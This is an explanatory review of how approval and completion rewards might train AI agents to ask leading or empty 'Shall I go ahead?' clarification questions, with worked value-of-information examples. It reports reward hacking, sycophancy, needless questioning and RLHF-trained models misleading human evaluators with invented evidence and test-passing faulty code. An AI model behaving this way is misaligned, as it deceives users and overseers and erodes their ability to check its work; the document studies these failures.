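# Training incentives for approval-seeking clarification questions in AI agents

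## Agents, clarification questions and how training rewards them

A clarification question is one that an AI agent asks its user, before or during a task, about what the user wants. People leave details out of their requests, and an agent that guesses them may delete the wrong files or write to the wrong customer. A well-chosen question prevents such mistakes. But an agent can also ask questions that are easy to answer "yes" to and don't change what it does next, and a busy user may like those just as much.

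Developers train agents partly on signs that people approve of the result and partly on whether the agent finished the task. Either kind of training might reward easy clarification questions over useful ones. No published study appears to have trained an agent on approval and measured this effect in isolation, so the evidence comes from related experiments, and part of the argument is inferred from how the rewards work.

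### Where a question fits into a task

An agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs it can call to search a database, edit a file or send an email. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, the model writes a message to a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model runs again. This cycle repeats until the model writes a message that ends its turn and returns control to the application. On each pass, the model can call another tool, ask the user a question and wait, or report that the work is done. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark of agents in long dialogues, has separate commands for messaging the user and for finishing, so a question is easy to tell from a closing remark in the log.

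A wrong guess about what the user wants does the most harm when the action is hard or impossible to reverse. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. It says the assistant should reason about which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate.

Suppose a user tells an agent to "clean up the old customer records before Friday's migration". The user may want the agent to archive inactive accounts or to delete duplicates that have accumulated over the years, and nothing in the database shows which. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, call descriptions "soft" when they permit several valid interpretations. They studied how people describe texts with words such as "originality", but "old" is soft in the same way. They add that clarification interrupts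 the user, so a system should request it only when the answer is worth more than the interruption.

If the agent does ask, it could write, "Do you mean inactive accounts or duplicates?" This wording is neutral because it names both readings and makes them equally easy to pick.

The agent could instead ask, "You mean the inactive accounts, right?" This is a leading question, worded so that one answer is easier to give than the others. The user can agree in one word, but correcting the agent takes a sentence and some attention. The question can still catch a mistake, because a user who wanted the duplicates deleted may object, though they may not if they are in a hurry.

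The agent could also ask, "I'll clean up the old records as you asked. Shall I go ahead?" The agent learns nothing about the request from the answer, because a user who means inactive accounts and a user who means duplicates will both say yes.

An informative question is one whose possible answers would lead the agent to act differently, and better. The neutral wording meets this definition. An approval-seeking question is one whose content or wording prevails because it draws agreement, rather than because the answer would settle an uncertainty that matters to the task. The second definition depends on why the content or wording prevails, so a single "Shall I go ahead?" in a log is not enough to show that an agent is seeking approval, since the user may have told it to check before acting.

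### Questions, confirmations and permission prompts

Three different events look to the user like "the agent asking". One is an open or multiple-choice question that the model writes because it needs direction. Anthropic's documentation for developers who build agents on its Claude models describes a tool for this. Each call has one to four questions with two to four options each, and the developer can add a free-text field. The neutral question about the customer records would fit this format, with "inactive accounts" and "duplicates" as the options.

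The model also writes yes/no confirmations itself, but these present a guess or a plan for the user to approve. The leading question and the empty question about the records are both confirmations. A confirmation can still be useful: "This will permanently delete 4,000 accounts; continue?" may give the user a reason to refuse.

Permission prompts come from the software around the model, not from the model choosing to ask. The software displays one when the model attempts an action that no rule has approved in advance, such as running a delete command. In a sample program that Anthropic supplies, the software shows the requested action and treats any reply other than "y" as a refusal. An agent that has just received a yes to its empty question may well trigger a permission prompt a moment later. A user who approves it will have said yes twice without stating which records are old.

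Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined make the user approve individual operations as the agent works. They write that a single coding task can set off dozens of these permission prompts, and that users turn into "OK-button machines". In Anthropic's kit, permission prompts and the model's own questions reach the application through the same function, so a developer who studies usage data and counts every yes without separating the two will mostly be measuring users' fatigue with clicking.

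On complex tasks, the coding agent Claude Code pauses to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, according to Anthropic research covered in The Decoder's news report *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) examines what agents ask about when they operate a computer for simulated users of varied character, who leave some of their requirements unsaid. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 24% concerned a requirement the user had omitted, 53% concerned one the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

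About three quarters of the questions did not address what the user had left out, but they were not necessarily approval-seeking. On tasks that involved taking an action, agents asked questions in 78% of cases where the user had requested a review first, mostly to confirm, and in 16% of cases where the user had told them to act. Much of the confirming was therefore at the user's request. Agents can also ask about something already stated because they read carelessly. The count does not show which training signal, if any, produced the pattern.

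### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scorer gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. The behavior the model learns therefore depends on what the reward measures.

An approval reward measures whether a person, or a model standing in for one, likes or accepts what the agent did. The simplest form is a direct rating, such as a thumbs-up or a score out of five, from the person who received the answer. Training needs far more scores than people are willing to give, so developers commonly use human judgments to train a second model, called a reward model, that predicts which responses people prefer and scores them accordingly.

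Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one such arrangement. Five annotators judged each pair of responses, and the company averaged the three judgments that agreed most. It used these labels to calibrate a reward model, which compared each new answer with a fixed reference answer and rated it on a five-level scale from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured. Each training conversation stopped after the user's first message, so if Beam, the model in training, replied with a question, the reward model scored that question without taking into account what the user's answer would have led to.

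In the user study *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants were more satisfied with an assistant that asked clarifying questions (5.3 on average) than with one that asked none (4.9). They also rated its understanding of their requirements higher and felt less need to double-check its answers. The gap in satisfaction is small and only just statistically significant (p = .043), and trust did not differ. Participants rated the usefulness of the questions at about 8 out of 10, so an approval reward that favoured asking would have reflected a real benefit. But the worry about approval rewards depends on whether an empty question would have pleased people nearly as much, and the study did not test this because it compared asking questions with asking none.

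A completion reward measures whether the agent finished the task or whether its result passed a check. For tasks that require tools, Reflection AI gave a score of one when the result met every criterion and zero otherwise. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) presents a method for training agents to clarify. The method starts with a standard completion reward, the overlap between the words of the final answer and those of the correct one, and adds a separate reward for the questions. Under a pure completion reward, a question earns credit only through the finished result, so an agent that asks an uninformative question and then guesses right gets the full score.

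Both kinds of training require answers to millions of agents' questions, more than any company can have people answer. Developers therefore use a simulated user, a language model that plays the user's part. In *ToolTurns*, the simulated user withholds part of the problem and includes the missing details in its replies when the agent asks. Reflection AI used a scripted character for some tasks and a model that disclosed details on request for others. Of its general tool-use tasks, 59% had such a partner, and a typical dialogue lasted about 13 turns.

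Simulated users can also rate the assistant. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the assistant was rewarded for approval, measured as the average score the simulated user gave it across the conversation. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated training environments, describes how simulated users progressed from cooperative to vague and emotional, and how rewards expanded from a single signal of task success to dedicated reward models.

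How helpful the simulated user is affects which questions are rewarded. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask questions and rewarded it when the answers raised the probability it assigned to the user's true goal. They warn that a simulated user who is too helpful will reveal the goal even in reply to a generic question, so the model earns its reward without learning to ask anything specific. They therefore used a strict simulated user that gives out information only in response to a specific and relevant question. The failure they describe concerns vague questions rather than leading ones, and the reward was for information rather than approval, but it shows how a question can score well for reasons that have little to do with its quality.

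### How a wording can win without any intention

Sycophancy and reward hacking are established terms for behaviour close to this problem. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as behaviour that prioritises affirming the user's beliefs, preferences or self-image in ways that compromise epistemic integrity, independent reasoning or appropriate correction. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with a narrower definition, the tendency to give responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), reward hacking occurs when a model improves its measured score by exploiting omissions or flaws in the measure without improving the intended outcome. The terms overlap, and *HARVE* (2026), which includes a test of how easily reward models are fooled, lists sycophantic responses as one of five categories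 of reward hacking. How well the empty question fits either term is debatable.

The central question is whether, over many thousands of training runs on the customer records request, approval rewards or completion rewards give higher scores to runs where the agent asks "Shall I go ahead?" than to runs where it asks "Do you mean inactive accounts or duplicates?" If either does, the agent will learn to ask the empty first question more often, even if it has no goal of pleasing anyone.

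Reflection AI gives a formula for this kind of spread, which it adapted from population genetics. Let π be the share of attempts that show some behaviour. Let g be the margin by which those attempts outscore the alternatives, measured in standard deviations of the scores for the same task, and let κη be a constant that reflects how fast the training recipe learns. The log-odds L of the behaviour, meaning the logarithm of π/(1 − π), then change at roughly this rate:

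dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

The behaviour grows if g is positive, shrinks if g is negative, and stays about as common as it was when reinforcement learning began if g is near zero. The formula has no term for intention. Suppose the empty question appears in 2% of attempts, and those attempts score slightly better than the rest. Growth is slow at first because π(1 − π) is only about 0.02. By the time half the attempts contain the question, that factor has reached 0.25 and the log-odds are rising about thirteen times as fast. The reward cannot act on a wording that never appears in the attempts.

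The company tested the approach on its own training runs. A companion equation for the reward, with its constant fitted to a single run, predicted the gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, against 0.46 for a simpler predictor. The formula above predicted whether particular misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different rewards. The behaviours Reflection AI names are stylistic, such as needless formatting and heavy use of templates. Applying the formula to the wording of questions is an inference, though not a large one, since the formula does not depend on what the behaviour is.

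Reflection AI also found that, after training on tasks that required asking a simulated user for missing information, its model began to ask unnecessary follow-up and clarifying questions in other conversations. The company counted unneeded follow-up questions and "clarifying instead of answering" among the common ways of gaming its preference-based reward, and it reduced both by adding penalties to that reward. This is direct evidence that training can teach a model to ask when it should not. It is unclear which signal was responsible, because the model was learning from completed tasks and from modelled human preferences in the same period. Reflection AI also did not report whether the unnecessary questions were worded to draw a yes.

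## What a clarification question is worth

Reflection AI counted some of its model's clarifying questions as unnecessary. Whether a question is necessary depends on what the agent would do without the answer and how much the answer could improve on that. Two standard measures of a question's worth are information gain, the amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty about what the user wants, and value of information, the amount by which it improves the result the agent can expect. The two measures can rank the same questions differently, and users may readily answer a question that scores poorly on both.

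The request to clean up the old customer records shows how each measure works, using invented numbers. Suppose the agent has to act before Friday. It assigns a probability of 0.6 that the user wants it to archive inactive accounts and 0.4 that the user wants it to delete duplicates. The right action scores +10 and the wrong one −20. Asking a question subtracts 1 from the score because it takes the user's time and attention.

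### How much an answer reveals

Uncertainty here means entropy, a quantity from information theory. It is zero when one possibility is certain, and for two possibilities it peaks at one bit when they are equally likely. If θ stands for the user's intent and p(θ) for its probability, the entropy is:

H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ)

For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 this comes to 0.97 bits. The information gain of a question is that entropy minus the entropy that remains, on average, after the answer y:

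I(θ; y) = H(θ) − Σ p(y) H(θ | y)

This quantity is also called the mutual information between the answer and the intent. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, derived such a measure from Shannon's work and applied it to experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Researchers have since turned versions of it into training rewards for agents. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a reply changes the agent's next action, and *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* measures how much more probable the reply makes the correct answer.

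The neutral question was "Do you mean inactive accounts or duplicates?" A truthful answer leaves no uncertainty, so the gain is the full 0.97 bits.

The leading question was "You mean the inactive accounts, right?" Suppose that users who want archiving say yes 98% of the time, and users who want the agent to delete duplicates also say yes 60% of the time, because agreeing takes less effort than correcting the agent. A yes then raises the probability that the user wants archiving only from 0.6 to 0.71, while a no lowers it to 0.07. On average, the question reduces uncertainty by about 0.19 bits, leaving 0.78 bits.

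The empty question was "I'll clean up the old records as you asked. Shall I go ahead?" Suppose 97% of users say yes whichever records they mean. The answer then leaves the probability of archiving at 0.6, so the gain is zero.

### How much an answer improves the result

Lindley's experimenter wanted knowledge, but an agent has to choose an action. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the decision-theoretic measure in a form suited to language-model agents. They credit the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer's book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and to a 1966 paper by Howard. Let b be the agent's current probabilities for the user's intent, and U(θ, a) the score of action a when the intent is θ. The best the agent can expect if it acts now is:

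V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

After an answer y the agent has revised probabilities b_y and can choose again. The value of a question q is the expected score with the answer minus the expected score without it:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value. If the highest result is above zero, it asks that question. Otherwise, it acts without asking.

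In the example, archiving without asking has an expected score of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and deleting duplicates without asking has an expected score of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8. An agent that must act without asking should therefore archive.

With a truthful answer to the neutral question, the agent always acts correctly and scores 10, or 9 after subtracting 1 for asking. After the leading question, it archives on a yes and deletes duplicates on a no. It is right in 74.8% of cases and wrong in 25.2%, so its expected score is 7.48 − 5.04 = 2.44, or 1.44 after the deduction. After either answer to the empty question, archiving still has the higher expected score, which is −2, or −3 after the deduction.

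| | Entropy of the answer (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Value before cost | Net expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No question | – | – | – | −2 |
| Neutral question | 0.97 | 0.97 | 12 | 9 |
| Leading question | 0.66 | 0.19 | 4.44 | 1.44 |
| Empty question | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

The leading question is valuable only when users say no, because after a yes the agent archives, as it would have done without asking. The question is therefore worth less the more readily people agree with it. If 89% of the users who want the agent to delete duplicates said yes, instead of 60%, its value would fall just below the cost of asking. At 97%, its value would be zero, the same as an empty question's.

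*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the value of a question before its cost is never negative, as long as asking doesn't change the available actions or their scores. This is because an agent can always ignore the answer. By this account, an empty question only wastes a little of the user's time, but it may do more harm than that. In *Is That Clear?*, questions in general made users less inclined to double-check the agent's work. If empty questions have the same effect, users will miss mistakes they would otherwise have caught, and the real cost will be higher than 1.

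### Information that changes nothing

An answer can remove a lot of uncertainty and still have no value for the task. The agent might ask which sales team created the inactive accounts and be surprised by the answer, but the question doesn't help if the agent would archive the accounts anyway.

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test built around such facts. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or scheduling crews, in which an operator knows facts missing from the agent's records. Optimization software finds the best plan with and without each fact, then uses these plans to compute the fact's regret, the worst-case loss of the safest plan while the agent does not know whether the fact holds. The loss runs from 0 for an optimal plan to 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. Regret measures the worst case, while value of information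 is an average, but both are zero when the same plan is best whether or not the fact holds.

One task is to choose a blend of candies. The best possible profit is $2,800 at today's prices, but would be $3,250 with the outdated price of glucose syrup. The best blend is the same at either price, so asking about the price of glucose syrup cannot improve the plan. The price of maltose does change the best blend, and its regret is 0.093.

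The worth of a fact also depends on what the agent already knows. In a task about door-to-door rides, one vehicle has to be back by 10:00. This fact has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that has learned every other hidden fact. For a limit of 25 minutes per ride, the regret instead rises from zero to 0.141. Judging from a log whether a question was worth asking therefore requires working out what the agent knew at the time.

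For many of the important facts, Tang and colleagues added a twin, which had the same form but described another object and didn't change the best plan. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins. On the larger tasks this small preference disappeared, and GPT-6.1 Sol learned only 37% of the facts that mattered despite asking 11.2 questions per task. These results are direct evidence that current agents are poor at choosing questions by their value, but they don't show that the models were seeking approval. The twins sounded just as important, so the models may simply have failed to work out which facts would change the plan.

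Choosing questions by information gain can produce the same waste. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared two versions of an agent that answers ambiguous queries. One chose questions by their value for the final answer and the other by information gain, and both accounted for the user's effort in reading and typing. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, the answers were about equally correct, but the methods based only on reducing uncertainty used 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. The users were simulated, though human annotators agreed with the simulated user's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases.

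### Unpredictable answers

It is tempting to judge a question by whether the agent could have guessed the answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use a second form of the information-gain formula that shows why this is not enough. They studied robots that learn how a person wants them to move by offering a choice between movements. In the notation used above, their formula is:

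I(θ; y) = H(y) − Σ p(θ) H(y | θ)

H(y), the entropy of the answer, measures how unpredictable the answer is to the agent. The sum after the minus sign measures how unpredictable the answer would still be if the agent knew the user's intent. Only the difference is information about intent.

For the neutral question, the formula gives 0.97 − 0 = 0.97 bits, because a truthful user's answer follows from what the user wants. For the leading question, it gives 0.66 − 0.47 = 0.19 bits. The empty question's answer has 0.19 bits of entropy, because 3% of users say no and the agent cannot predict which ones. These users may be in a meeting or have misread the message, but a no is equally likely whichever records they mean, so the formula gives 0.19 − 0.19 = 0. A developer who looked only at the entropy of the empty question's answer might conclude that the question was as informative as the leading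 one.

Bıyık and colleagues found this flaw in volume removal, a popular method for choosing a robot's questions. The method selects the question expected to rule out the most hypotheses about the person's preferences. They proved that a choice between two identical movements gets the highest possible score. The person has no basis for choosing and picks at random, so the answer is as unpredictable as possible, but the robot learns nothing from it. The same question gets the lowest possible score under information gain.

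A database agent could ask an equivalent question: "Shall I start with the customers from A to M or from N to Z?" If users don't care and pick at random, the answer has a full bit of entropy, more than the answer to the neutral question, but it contains no information about which records are old.

### When nearly everyone says yes

A question can be useful even if users almost always agree. For example, an agent might ask, "This will permanently delete 4,000 accounts; continue?" If the deletion would be a mistake in 3% of cases, with a loss of 1,000 each time, and the user refuses in exactly those cases, the question prevents an average loss of 0.03 × 1,000 = 30, or 29 after subtracting 1 for asking.

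Users say yes to this confirmation 97% of the time, as often as they do to the empty question, so the entropy of the answer is also the same, at 0.19 bits. But unlike a no to the empty question, a no to the confirmation identifies a user who does not want the deletion. The yes rate doesn't show this difference. Detecting it requires evidence about what the users who refused wanted, or about what the agent did after they refused.

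Information gain and value can differ widely because information gain doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. The neutral question yields about five times as much information as the confirmation but has less than half its value (12 against 30). Even if tired users caught only one bad deletion in ten, the confirmation would be worth 3, still more than the 1 deducted for asking it. It would not be worth asking if they caught fewer than one in thirty.

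Dong and colleagues tested whether an agent that estimates value adapts to the stakes. The agent asked yes/no questions to either guess an animal, for a reward of 1, or diagnose a disease, for a reward of 10, with the same penalty per question in both tasks. In the medical task, it kept asking for several rounds after a rule based on confidence alone would have stopped.

An agent may have no reason to ask if a mistake is easy to undo. Suppose it could reverse a wrong clean-up after the user complained, then do the right thing, lowering its score by a total of 2. Acting at once would score 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, slightly more than the 9 from asking the neutral question first. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, the agent compares the value of an answer with the value of a later correction. When simulated users could correct answers, the agent asked fewer questions, and the total of questions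 and corrections also fell. The other methods they tested did not adapt in this way. An agent that asks before harmless, reversible steps but not before deleting files is asking at the wrong times, however many questions it asks.

### Easy questions

Research on preference learning suggests that good questions should be easy to answer, even though approval-seeking questions are also easy to say yes to. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast a person wants it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would split the possibilities in half, but few people could tell the two speeds apart, so their answers would be close to random and the robot would learn little.

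In their formula for information gain, the sum after the minus sign lowers the score of any question that people answer unreliably. The method therefore favours easy questions without a separate reward for ease. They tested this with 15 people who watched simulations and 12 who watched a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in random order, and rated how easy it was to choose an answer. People found the information-gain questions easier in both simulated settings and with the real arm. In the simulated settings, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions.

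These were small studies in which people chose between movements, and neither movement was the agreeable answer the way "yes" is. Still, they show that a question can be both easy and informative, and they suggest a more careful definition of ease. For Bıyık and colleagues, a question is easy when people know which answer fits what they want. The neutral question about the records is easy in this sense.

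For users who want the agent to delete duplicates, the leading question is easy to answer but hard to answer correctly. They split 60 to 40 between yes and no, which is nearly as noisy as a coin toss. The empty question is easy to answer correctly because nearly everyone knows they want to say yes, but they all say it for the same reason, so the agent learns nothing about the records. Making a question easy is a problem only when the agent learns less as a result.

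### What the agent has to estimate

In the example, the probabilities were given. A real agent has to estimate how likely each intent is, how users with that intent would answer, and how bad a mistake would be. Dong and colleagues have the language model make the first two estimates by giving a probability for each possible intent and then predicting how a user with that intent would reply. They allow only yes/no and multiple-choice questions to keep the calculation manageable.

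The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 test conditions. It did worse when the penalty for asking a question was high. At the highest penalty tested in the guessing game, an agent that never asked scored 0 while the method scored −0.96, so it was still asking questions whose answers were worth less than the penalty. The model's stated probabilities were also less reliable for medical diagnosis than for guessing animals, although mistakes in diagnosis are more serious.

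The burden a question places on the user is also uncertain. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, which they describe as a simplification. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents should ask questions during long tasks, cites earlier research which found that the timing of an interruption affects the outcome of a task. A question may therefore burden the user less before the clean-up starts than halfway through.

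An agent is most likely to misjudge the value of a leading question by mispredicting how users will reply. If it assumes that users always answer truthfully, it expects a yes to "You mean the inactive accounts, right?" only from users who want archiving. It then calculates a net score of 9, the same as for the neutral question. If users agree as readily as in the example, the true score is 1.44. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that their method held up when the simulated user was inattentive, but inattention doesn't necessarily make users more likely to say yes. An agent that mispredicts replies could follow the value-of-information rule exactly and still have no reason to prefer the neutral wording.

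## When raters' approval is the reward

Training could teach an agent to prefer the neutral or the leading wording only if the two earn different rewards. Under an approval reward, that depends on what raters like in a question. Raters often score a question before anyone has answered it, so the score doesn't reflect what the answer would have changed.

Experiments show that human raters favour agreement to some degree, that some model raters favour it more, and that an agent can learn to ask for more information instead of admitting a failure. None compares ratings of neutral and leading clarification questions, so the claim that raters favour leading ones is an inference.

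### From a rating to a changed question

Suppose a developer trains an agent on the request "Clean up the old customer records," and the agent writes 16 replies. In some, it guesses that the user means inactive accounts and reports the job as done. In others, it asks "Do you mean inactive accounts or duplicates?" or "Shall I go ahead?" A rater scores all 16, and the training program reinforces the best-rated ones.

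The training program uses only the raters' scores, so if "Shall I go ahead?" scores well because it is short and polite, the program reinforces the question as strongly as if it had prevented a mistake. Raters cannot correct this because they see the question but not the records the agent later deletes.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training on approval. The oracle reward reflects what the developer really wants, such as a correct program. The human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time. The training reward is an automatic imitation of that verdict, usually produced by a reward model.

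For the questions about the customer records, the oracle reward is the net expected score worked out earlier, which is 9 for the neutral question and −3 for the empty one. The human reward is the rater's impression of the question, and the training reward is a prediction of that impression. Optimization increases the training reward, so the agent gets better at cleaning up records only where the training reward agrees with the oracle reward.

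### Why raters might discourage questions

Annotators usually read a conversation and rank several candidates for the assistant's next message. An answer based on a guess looks more finished than a clarifying question, which leaves the task undone. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, argue that annotators may therefore prefer complete but presumptuous answers. They suspect this is why models such as GPT-4 and Gemini answered an ambiguous question about football by assuming one meaning of the word.

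They present this as speculation about how developers had trained those models. Their own experiment supports it indirectly. They trained three models on labels that took the next exchange into account, a remedy discussed in a later section, and these models matched users' intended answers 4–5% better than models trained on standard labels. But simulated users supplied the new labels, so the result doesn't show how real annotators score a question.

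Shaikh and colleagues (2024) come closer to a direct measurement in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They counted the moves speakers use to check that they understand each other, including clarifying questions, and found that training on contemporary preference data made models produce fewer of these moves. A 2025 follow-up, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, reported that language models were three times less likely than people to initiate clarification.

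More recent evidence suggests that approval can also favour questions. In the user study *Is That Clear?*, people were slightly more satisfied with an assistant that asked questions. This fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation, because the participants had experienced the results of the questions. Reflection AI's Beam model is harder to reconcile with that explanation. Its preference-based reward looked at a single reply, yet "clarifying instead of answering" was one of the common ways the model gamed it. A single-turn reward can evidently favour or suppress questions, depending on the raters, the reward model and the answers it compares, so the direction of its effect on a system trained in 2026 has to be measured.

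### Which questions survive

Even if raters generally prefer answers over questions, they may dislike some questions more than others. Suppose, for example, that raters give a complete answer 7 points, the empty question 6 and the neutral question 5, and that in each round of training, each extra point doubles a reply's frequency relative to another's.

| Reply | Rating | Share at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
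|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete answer based on a guess | 7 | 80% | 91.4% | 96.2% |
| Empty question | 6 | 10% | 5.7% | 3.0% |
| Neutral question | 5 | 10% | 2.9% | 0.8% |

Both questions become rarer, but the neutral one declines faster, so the share of questions that are empty rises from half at the start to four out of five after two rounds. A developer who tracked only how often the agent asks would see a drop from 20% to under 4% and might conclude that the agent had stopped bothering users unnecessarily.

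A fixed bonus for asking would not restore the original mixture. It raises the reward for both questions by the same amount, so the empty one still scores a point higher than the neutral one. Both become more common, but the empty one still increases faster.

All of this assumes the one-point gap. The gap is plausible because "Shall I go ahead?" repeats the user's instruction and suggests quick progress, while the neutral question shows users that their request was unclear and makes them think. But a rater might instead find the empty question pointless and give the neutral one credit for noticing the ambiguity. The gap would then be reversed, and approval training would reinforce the better question.

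The best evidence on what raters reward concerns answers rather than clarifying questions. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of replies from a human preference dataset Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict from these features which reply the human annotator had chosen. It was right for 71.3% of the pairs that were not used to fit it.

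Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which reply annotators preferred, though not always the top one. The effect was small, with any single feature shifting the probability of preference by at most about six percentage points. Annotators also favoured truthful replies. If leading wording had an effect of about six points, raters would choose it over otherwise identical neutral wording about 56% of the time.

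Even a small scoring margin can matter over a long training run. By Reflection AI's growth formula, halving a constant margin doubles the time a behaviour takes to spread but doesn't stop it. A competing pressure, such as raters' preference for truthful or useful replies, could stop it if that pressure also affects how questions are worded.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 favored agreement over correction. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions and asked for a comment, and had the model score different replies. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare correction was a sentence such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", so it was less detailed and polished than the persuasive reply, as well as disagreeing with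 the user.

Corrections that explained the user's mistake did much better. The preference model usually ranked them above the agreeable reply, although for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeable one 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. An explanation might also help a neutral question, such as "I found both inactive accounts and duplicates, and removing the wrong ones can't be undone. Which do you mean?" This shows the rater why the agent interrupted, but this work didn't test whether raters would score it higher.

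Optimizing against the preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 replies and kept the one the preference model scored highest, two of three kinds of sycophancy decreased. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, two kinds increased, including giving warmer feedback on arguments the user said they liked. Sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so approval was not its only source. An agent could likewise learn to ask "Shall I go ahead?" by imitating human conversations, and approval training might then merely fail to remove the habit.

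### Approval without better work

In Sharma and colleagues' study, crowd-workers judged replies written for the experiment. Wen and colleagues studied what happens to people's judgments after a model has been trained on approval by ordinary methods. They used programming problems and questions about long passages, both with known correct answers. For the passage questions, the model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice.

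For the passages, the researchers trained one model with a reward model fitted to people's judgments of such arguments, and another with a general reward model fitted to votes from a public website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check code. Their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

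They then recruited 35 people to judge the arguments and 10 students with programming experience to judge the code. The evaluators had three minutes per argument and ten minutes per program, and earned more when they were right. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

After training, the evaluators accepted more of the output as correct, but the output was barely more correct. Approval rose by 6.0 percentage points with the task-specific reward model, by 9.4 with the general one and by 14.3 for programs. The share of wrong answers that the evaluators accepted also rose, from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific reward model, from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general one and by 18.3 points for programs.

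The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests. This was an unintended result of rewarding what people could check in a short time.

These results involve real people, which makes them stronger evidence than simulations, but the models were not asking questions. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the passage or the program in front of them and could have found the mistake with more time. Someone who rates "Shall I go ahead?" on its own has nothing comparable to check, because the harm lies in a later action. Raters are probably at least as easy to mislead about the worth of a question, though Wen and colleagues did not measure this.

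### When the rater is a language model

Reward models and simulated users do most of the rating in practice, and their ratings differ from people's. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured the difference for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 queries and produced pairs of replies that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the choices of four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges.

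Across the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. People chose the more sycophantic reply about 50% of the time, so on balance they were indifferent to it. The reward models chose it at a similar rate, though they often disagreed with people about individual pairs, but the language models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time.

If the same holds for questions, leading wording would raise a language model's rating of a question more than a person's. An agent trained with a simulated user that also scores it could then learn to ask leading questions that real users don't particularly like. This is an inference from replies that flattered the user, such as by praising an insightful question, or agreed with the user's opinion, and asking "You mean the inactive accounts, right?" is a much milder form of agreement.

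The result for vagueness may be just as relevant. Here the reward models conflicted with the human majority more than half the time, and tended to favour replies that made many broad claims over replies that made a few specific ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements escape criticism because they are harder to prove wrong. The empty question has the same advantage, because "the old records as you asked" is correct whichever records the user means. The neutral question names two readings, so a rater may object that it has missed a third.

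They also examined the reward models' training data. Some features were only slightly more common in the replies people chose than in those they rejected. For example, when only one of the two replies contained jargon, people chose that reply 54.4% of the time. Yet on the test pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices. A reward model can thus turn a weak pattern in human choices into a strong preference. Even if human raters were nearly indifferent between the neutral and the leading question, a reward model trained on their choices might clearly prefer one of them.

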